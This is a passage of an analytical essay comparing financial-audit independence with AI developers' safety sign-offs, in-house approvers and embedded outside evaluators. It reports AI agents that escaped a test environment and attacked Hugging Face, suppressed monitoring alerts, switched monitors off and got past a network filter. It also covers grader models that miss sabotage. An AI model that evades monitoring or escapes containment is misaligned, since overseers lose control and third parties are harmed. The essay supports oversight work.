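Korean companies dispute that the regulator's choice of auditors was responsible for the improvement. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, discretionary accruals at the companies concerned fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, the year before their new auditors arrived. The companies conclude that the prospect of replacement had worked and that the regulator did not need to choose the auditors.

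Their argument is reasonable, but it also supports rotation, even if it counts against designation, because an auditor who knows that a stranger will soon read its working papers faces a higher chance of exposure. The companies and their auditors may also have tidied up because they knew they had not chosen the stranger. If so, letting companies choose would lose part of the effect.

### Inspecting the auditors

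Inspection does not change how auditors are appointed or paid, but it makes poor audits more likely to be exposed. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett tested whether investors noticed when the PCAOB began inspecting. Inspection began to matter for different companies on different dates, depending on their auditor, the end of their financial year and the order in which the PCAOB reached the audit firms. These differences let the researchers separate the effect of inspection from other events of the period.

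Once inspections covered a company's auditor, investors reacted more strongly to its profit announcements and traded more when it filed its annual report, evidently because they trusted the figures more. Their trust is only indirect evidence that audits had improved, since investors could not observe an audit's quality any better than before.

The inspectors' own results are harder to interpret. Their most serious finding is that an auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. They found this in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in the 2023 inspections. Thomson Reuters reports that the figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 rates were 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG.

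George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the probability that luck explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. The rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. The PCAOB explained the previous year's improvement in a staff study but published none this time. It also dated the previous year's four reports on the same day, while this year's dates range from May 21 to July 22, 2026.

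Audit firms see a draft report and have 30 days to object. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed. He admits that this is speculation based on other speculation, and the law keeps the exchanges secret. Even if he is right, the firms used a procedure that Congress gave them, and the removed findings may have been mistaken, so this would fall well short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

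His calculation also leaves other explanations open. Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, so the rate could change because they picked different audits, even if neither the auditors nor the inspectors' standards changed. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the rate also fell at BDO, a smaller competitor, from 60% to 34% in the same year. That is consistent with better audits or more lenient inspectors across all firms, and it makes special treatment for the biggest firms a less complete explanation.

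Enforcement has weakened as well. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB completed most of the 2025 cases before Erica Williams resigned as chair.

The industry's own body, the Center for Audit Quality, cautions against using deficiency rates to rank firms or compare years. It points out that only one of the 312 audits inspectors reviewed in 2025 led the company to restate its accounts. This is reassuring about the accounts, but a restatement can take years to appear.

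Audit firms provide little of the PCAOB's funding and do not appoint its members. The SEC controls its budget and appoints its members, so strict inspection depends on the SEC wanting it, and investors cannot tell whether the SEC still does. In Gujarat, engineering colleges took a second reading of the same chimney, which anyone could compare with the first. The PCAOB publishes no comparable check on its inspections, so an 8% deficiency rate could reflect good audits or lenient inspectors.

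The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence for them, which is not the same as how well they might work.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay, re-checks and a bonus, all together | Randomised trial at 473 Indian factories | False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest plants polluted less | Strong for the package, in one setting over two years |
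| Public inspection | Staggered start of PCAOB inspections | Investors trusted reported profits more | Moderate on trust, weak on audit quality |
| Charging investors instead of issuers | S&P's switch in 1974, compared with Moody's | Stricter ratings when investors paid | Moderate on strictness, disputed on accuracy |
| Bonus for accuracy alone | Timing within the Indian trial | Higher reported pollution once the bonus began | Suggestive |
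| Regulator picks, company pays | Korea since 2019 | Better reporting, some of it before the new auditor arrived | Early and disputed |
| Compulsory change of audit firm | Italy's nine-year limit | Higher costs, weak early years, a better last term | Mixed |
| Limits on consulting for audit clients | Comparisons of US companies' fees | Results change with the method | Weak |

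## Safety sign-offs by AI developers' own staff

The Gujarat trial changed who picked and paid the approver. AI developers still pick and pay their own, because the people who approve a model as safe are their employees. The developers also write the standard those employees apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, have each published a standard for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging its developer's work.

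### From tests to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, describes the sign-off chain in the most detail. Anthropic's specialists test its models' capabilities and behavior, with some tests by outsiders, and write a risk report. Colleagues check the method and evidence for gaps, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two.

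They send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it, along with their decision and the internal criticism. Anthropic created the Trust to elect some of the company's directors, and designed it so that its members would have no financial interest in the company. The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

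The reports come out every three to six months, not with each model. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the company itself decides whether a model meets that description.

At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch and that company leaders would brief it on the safety tests of major models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework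 remained the foundation of its approach.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff write a safety case when a model reaches a listed level of dangerous capability. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the safeguards are sufficient. A corporate governance body must find it adequate before the model's general release. The bodies the framework lists are internal councils of Google and Google DeepMind.

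So on an ordinary release, an employee can object at several points, but the people with the final say also run the business.

### Models that help to grade models

Some of the evidence that approvers read comes from the developer's own models. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, and noted that its own models had made the ratings behind the estimate. The estimate is relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's policy that depends on how far AI has automated research, though it doesn't decide any release.

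A model used as a grader has no salary to protect, but it may share the blind spots of the model it grades, particularly if the same company trained both in similar ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100,000 test transcripts show a model sabotaging its work, and that a related model grading them misses 40 of the 50. If staff read every transcript the grader flags plus 1,000 picked at random, they have about a 67% chance of seeing none of the 40. They would still see the ten it flagged, which might be enough to alert them unless all ten looked like one minor fault.

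Deliberate tampering would be worse. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems used widely inside a developer might manipulate the evidence for their successors' safety, and recommends very high standards of proof once AI does much of the analysis. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents can do this, managers are no longer the only ones who control information.

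### What an in-house approver stands to lose

AI developers commonly pay their staff partly in shares. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its risk reports, and anyone above them in their own organisation, from having a financial interest in the company. Its policy has no such rule for the two people who approve the reports.

Suppose a safety lead holds $4 million in shares. Blocking a release would cut their value by 2%, and a disaster after release would make them worthless. Blocking would cost her $80,000, so on average she gains from approving whenever the chance of a disaster is below 2%. Her shares give her a reason to be careful that a fixed salary would not, but she can't lose more than $4 million. If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage to the public, a release with a 1% chance of causing one costs the public $1 billion on average, and she still gains by approving it.

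Companies can also use employees' shares to deter criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Anthropic's policy now rules out contracts that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

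An employer can remove an approver by dismissing them or by reorganising. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may do the work just as well, but they also have other duties, and a manager can set aside one of several duties more quietly than they can overrule a dedicated team.

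Both companies' approval processes have people check their own work. OpenAI's advisory group recommends what safeguards a model needs and, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework, later assesses how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic limits the conflict over complaints by letting staff take them to an executive who does not report to the officer, and by requiring that complaints about the officer's own conduct also go to a board member.

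In-house approvers have better access to information than most approvers. They can examine the model, the training records and each other's work, and no client decides which files they see. Dependence reappears at board level, because OpenAI's board committee hears about the tests from the leaders whose decisions it oversees, much as Enron's audit committee heard about the accounts from managers and from Andersen. Anthropic improves on this by sending its board the internal criticism along with the report. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were entitled to a completely unredacted report. The company then narrowed that group to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of some material and its own growth. Secrets are still hard to keep among 200 people, so the report's writers have a reason to be frank.

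### A standard the company can rewrite

An AI developer writes its own rules, whereas auditors apply accounting rules that other people wrote and Boeing's representatives applied FAA regulations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's rules, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic used this power to drop its best-known promise. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits it to delay in only two cases. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that has doubled the pace of AI progress, and has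 clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all its competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. That argument is serious, and a promise that a company would break under pressure does little good. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. The company that gains from the argument also judges whether its conditions hold, for instance whether it is far enough ahead.

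On February 10 Anthropic (2026) had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise as its models were nearing the point where it might have constrained the company. This timing is not evidence that Anthropic was dodging the threshold, since a comprehensive rewrite of the policy probably took longer than two weeks. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which had always been true.

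Smaller changes show how the same people can adjust a standard as they apply it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months, arguing that the old schedule encouraged rushed work. In July 2026 it decided that its threshold for automated research would not be met if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic published both changes, and both have reasonable explanations, but an auditor could not extend a deadline it had missed.

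OpenAI also loosened its standard in April 2025. It had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", but it left itself room to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

A company can also avoid a rule by interpreting it in its own favour. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models capable of working independently over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability in the company's tests or in the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group. It also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability (Fortune, 2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused the company of neither following its plan nor updating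 it before the release. Without an agreed measure, outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group judged correctly. Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that unconscious bias is likely when a rule is this open to interpretation.

California law limits this freedom a little. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer still writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

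### Developers that stopped

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and software. Over the next two months, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work they wanted to do.

| 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face |
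| August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a network filter |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

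OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India attributed OpenAI's September pause to the network filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

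These decisions are good evidence that a developer can deny itself something valuable. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have found a cheaper way to do so. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most convincing case, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model.

They are weaker evidence that the approval chains work. All four came after the Hugging Face attack, when regulators and reporters were watching closely. Andersen also became stricter about Enron's restricted shares once its client was in trouble, as DeAngelo's reasoning predicts, because staying silent is riskier for an auditor when exposure is likely. The reports also describe decisions by the company, so they don't show whether an approver refused and management gave way, or management decided on its own. And the public rarely hears about refusals that managers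 overrule, so nobody outside can compare them with the refusals that managers accept.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. None of them made the final decision on releases, but they supplied the evidence and outside contacts that a sound approval depends on.

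The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

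In a joint letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking to the news site The Information concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

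According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. In a memo to staff, a research leader "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. thezvi, a blogger who writes about AI, argues that OpenAI would have endorsed the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, so the endorsement is weak evidence of its intentions.

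The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI has not disclosed which information the three mishandled, what harm this did, or whether it has dismissed less outspoken employees for the same thing. The company may have legal reasons not to discuss former staff, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employer can find a real breach of the rules and pursue it harder because the employee is troublesome. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that it let him say so, which is some evidence that the company tolerated open criticism, at least for a while.

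The effect on other approvers is the same whatever OpenAI's motive was. Andersen took Carl Bass off the Enron work, but he kept his job. Colleagues of the three researchers now know that someone whose duties included talking to an evaluator lost his job, and that he believes those conversations were the reason. Their easiest response is to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rules for such conversations, as requested in the letter.

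### What the law protects

Section 806 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud. It gives little protection to staff who think a model is dangerous but know of no fraud, or to staff of companies that have not gone public.

California's 2025 Act fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The employees need only have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees. Large developers must also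 run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about reports every quarter.

The Act covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators. An employee in Korbak's position who gave METR information that his employer considered confidential would therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one who gave it to the attorney general, even if the company had invited METR in. The Act also protects only reports of a substantial danger or a breach of the Act, and much of an approver's work consists of smaller doubts that may prove unfounded.

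### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. A year earlier, after a long investigation of the company's restructuring plans, his office had negotiated concessions meant to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

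The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents.

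OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, that they are not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

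If the state proves its case, the main failure will have been that approvers didn't know enough. A safety panel can't refuse to continue a test because of escapes nobody has told it about. If staff instead saw the signs and carried on, the failure will have been that they were unwilling to stop, which better monitoring would not have fixed. The trial may show which it was, because a court can compel OpenAI to produce the internal records it has so far withheld from the state.

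The state is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents and two named defendants would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, and the orders would matter far more than the penalties.

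### The case for approval from the inside

The strongest argument for in-house approval is that much of the danger comes before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models still under test, so an approver who judged only finished products would have had no chance to refuse approval. Staff can watch a model throughout its training and stop a run on the day something goes wrong. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer gets the risk report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, by which time the company may already have acted on the report.

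Employees also know the systems. At Boeing, the people who asked the right questions about MCAS were authorised representatives employed by the company, while most of the FAA's staff did not know enough to ask them. In-house staff can fix a fault instead of only reporting it, and they can read material that a developer would hesitate to show anyone else. Replacing them would be difficult because, according to Anthropic's policy, there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of this kind.

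Some staff speak out even though they depend on their employer for a salary. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow the development of advanced AI, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff of the leading developers. The signatories risked their employers' displeasure, but signing alongside many others was less risky than being the one engineer who refuses to approve a particular release.

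These arguments support having employees do the testing and raise objections. They are much weaker reasons to give the company the final decision, and Anthropic partly agrees, since its policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Speed matters most when something has to stop, so a developer could let any senior safety employee halt a training run but require someone outside the company to agree before it resumes.

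## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

An outsider can judge whether a halted training run should resume only if they know what went wrong, and until 2026 few outsiders did. Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that assess its models or safety practices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), they mostly tested models through an external interface before release. They could not see how the developer used a model internally or how well it monitored the model. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let such evaluators in, on noticeably different terms.

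Like an outside auditor, an embedded evaluator examines evidence that the public can't see and publishes an opinion on it. But a listed company must have its auditor's report, while the reported terms of the two agreements don't require a developer to get an evaluator's consent before it trains or releases a model.

### Reviews before autumn 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that did much of the earlier work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its first arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots, for which the companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits. METR wanted formal arrangements, with commitments on access.

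METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic staff and data from earlier tests, and answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.

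METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning towards bad ends without the tests revealing it. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR also judged the redactions reasonable, after persuading Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted material. These exchanges improved the report, but they also meant that METR was judging a text its own advice had shaped.

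METR has published unfavourable opinions too. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. METR (2026) released both the original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix on how they differed.

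Three short placements inside developers followed the same year. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal agents, which Charnock and colleagues count as the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did similar work at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI escorted the two researchers on site and supplied devices that stayed in the building. It received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could cut sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the cuts, so readers could not tell where anything was missing.

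METR and Redwood also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because early drafts of their report left questions open and OpenAI agreed to extra visits. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment for this inquiry, according to its *Featured Research* page, but OpenAI still controlled its access throughout.

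### The evaluators' own standards

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, promised them employee-like access at his. Six days after Altman's pledge, a group of twelve research organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

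- Evaluators should be independent. No developer should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak to the developer's board without a filter, and any redactions should be limited in time and purpose.
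- Developers should not retaliate, for instance by suing, and evaluators need funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- Access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and include candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Like the Sarbanes–Oxley rules, the independence condition allows fees. The fourth condition gives evaluators more protection than auditors have, because an audit firm that upsets a client has no promise of income afterwards.

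The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Among other things, it requires that the company under evaluation not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the December 4, 2025 version and names Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among those who wrote it. The open letter gives their employers as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of which evaluate AI models, so evaluators wrote their own independence rules, as accountants once did.

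### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

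METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto but can require METR to cut material in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the cuts were justified, but not what they contained. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer's terms at OpenAI.

The terms seem to have been difficult to negotiate. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently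 become more open.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is building three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow review | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | No named evaluator yet |
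| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has good reason to read such a review first, since a careless detail could help someone build a weapon. But a reader who sees a favourable review from the lowest tier can't tell whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published. Infobae reports that Anthropic says evaluators of advanced models need expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. Evaluators in the lowest tier lack that freedom.

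Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks. The access may be similar, but a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16. It linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it and other companies accepted independent assessment of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do.

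Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI testing the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

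METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is probably right, and that is fine as long as nobody mistakes it for an independent assessment.

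Apollo's agreement is the best documented of the four, so the table sets it beside METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no payment for such assessments; developers supply access and computing | Apollo generally asks for a market-rate fee; no figure reported |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
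| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access to staff | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | METR decides | Two reports; Apollo reaches its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can criticise them | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
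| Conflicts of interest | METR promises to disclose any it cannot mitigate | Apollo has its own policy and refuses pay that depends on the result |
| Cooling-off period | None reported | None reported |
| Who settles disputes | No arbiter reported | No arbiter reported |

Apollo also accepted a restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can look for proof in the records it is allowed to see, or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers will not learn about the monitor.

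The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken and a company should not have to answer for rumors. But it weakens the most useful thing an insider can offer, a fact that isn't in any document. Charnock and colleagues argue that interviews let evaluators compare official accounts with staff members' experience, which increases confidence that nobody is withholding anything important.

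Charnock and colleagues suggest writing cooling-off periods into evaluators' contracts to protect the developer's intellectual property. These would stop an evaluator from taking one company's secrets to another, but they would not necessarily stop the developer under assessment from hiring her, which is the danger the Sarbanes–Oxley rule addresses.

Without an arbiter, an evaluator who objects to a redaction can only complain in public. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or a similar body, and to a government if that fails. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control and to state whether a redaction matters to their conclusions. METR and Apollo both have some freedom to do this. The public can then give less weight to a heavily redacted report, but it cannot know how much less.

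METR now works at both companies under different terms, so readers can compare its reports from each, much as Duflo and colleagues compared reports from audit firms in Gujarat that worked under both systems. But the sample is only two developers, and nobody is repeating METR's assessments to check them.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's answer

Several AI safety researchers say that OpenAI's terms fall far short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the company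 would learn that the employee had come forward.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Korbak has a grievance, but Mowshowitz, who welcomed the programme and thought the four assessors were well chosen, also concluded that it did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise.

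OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

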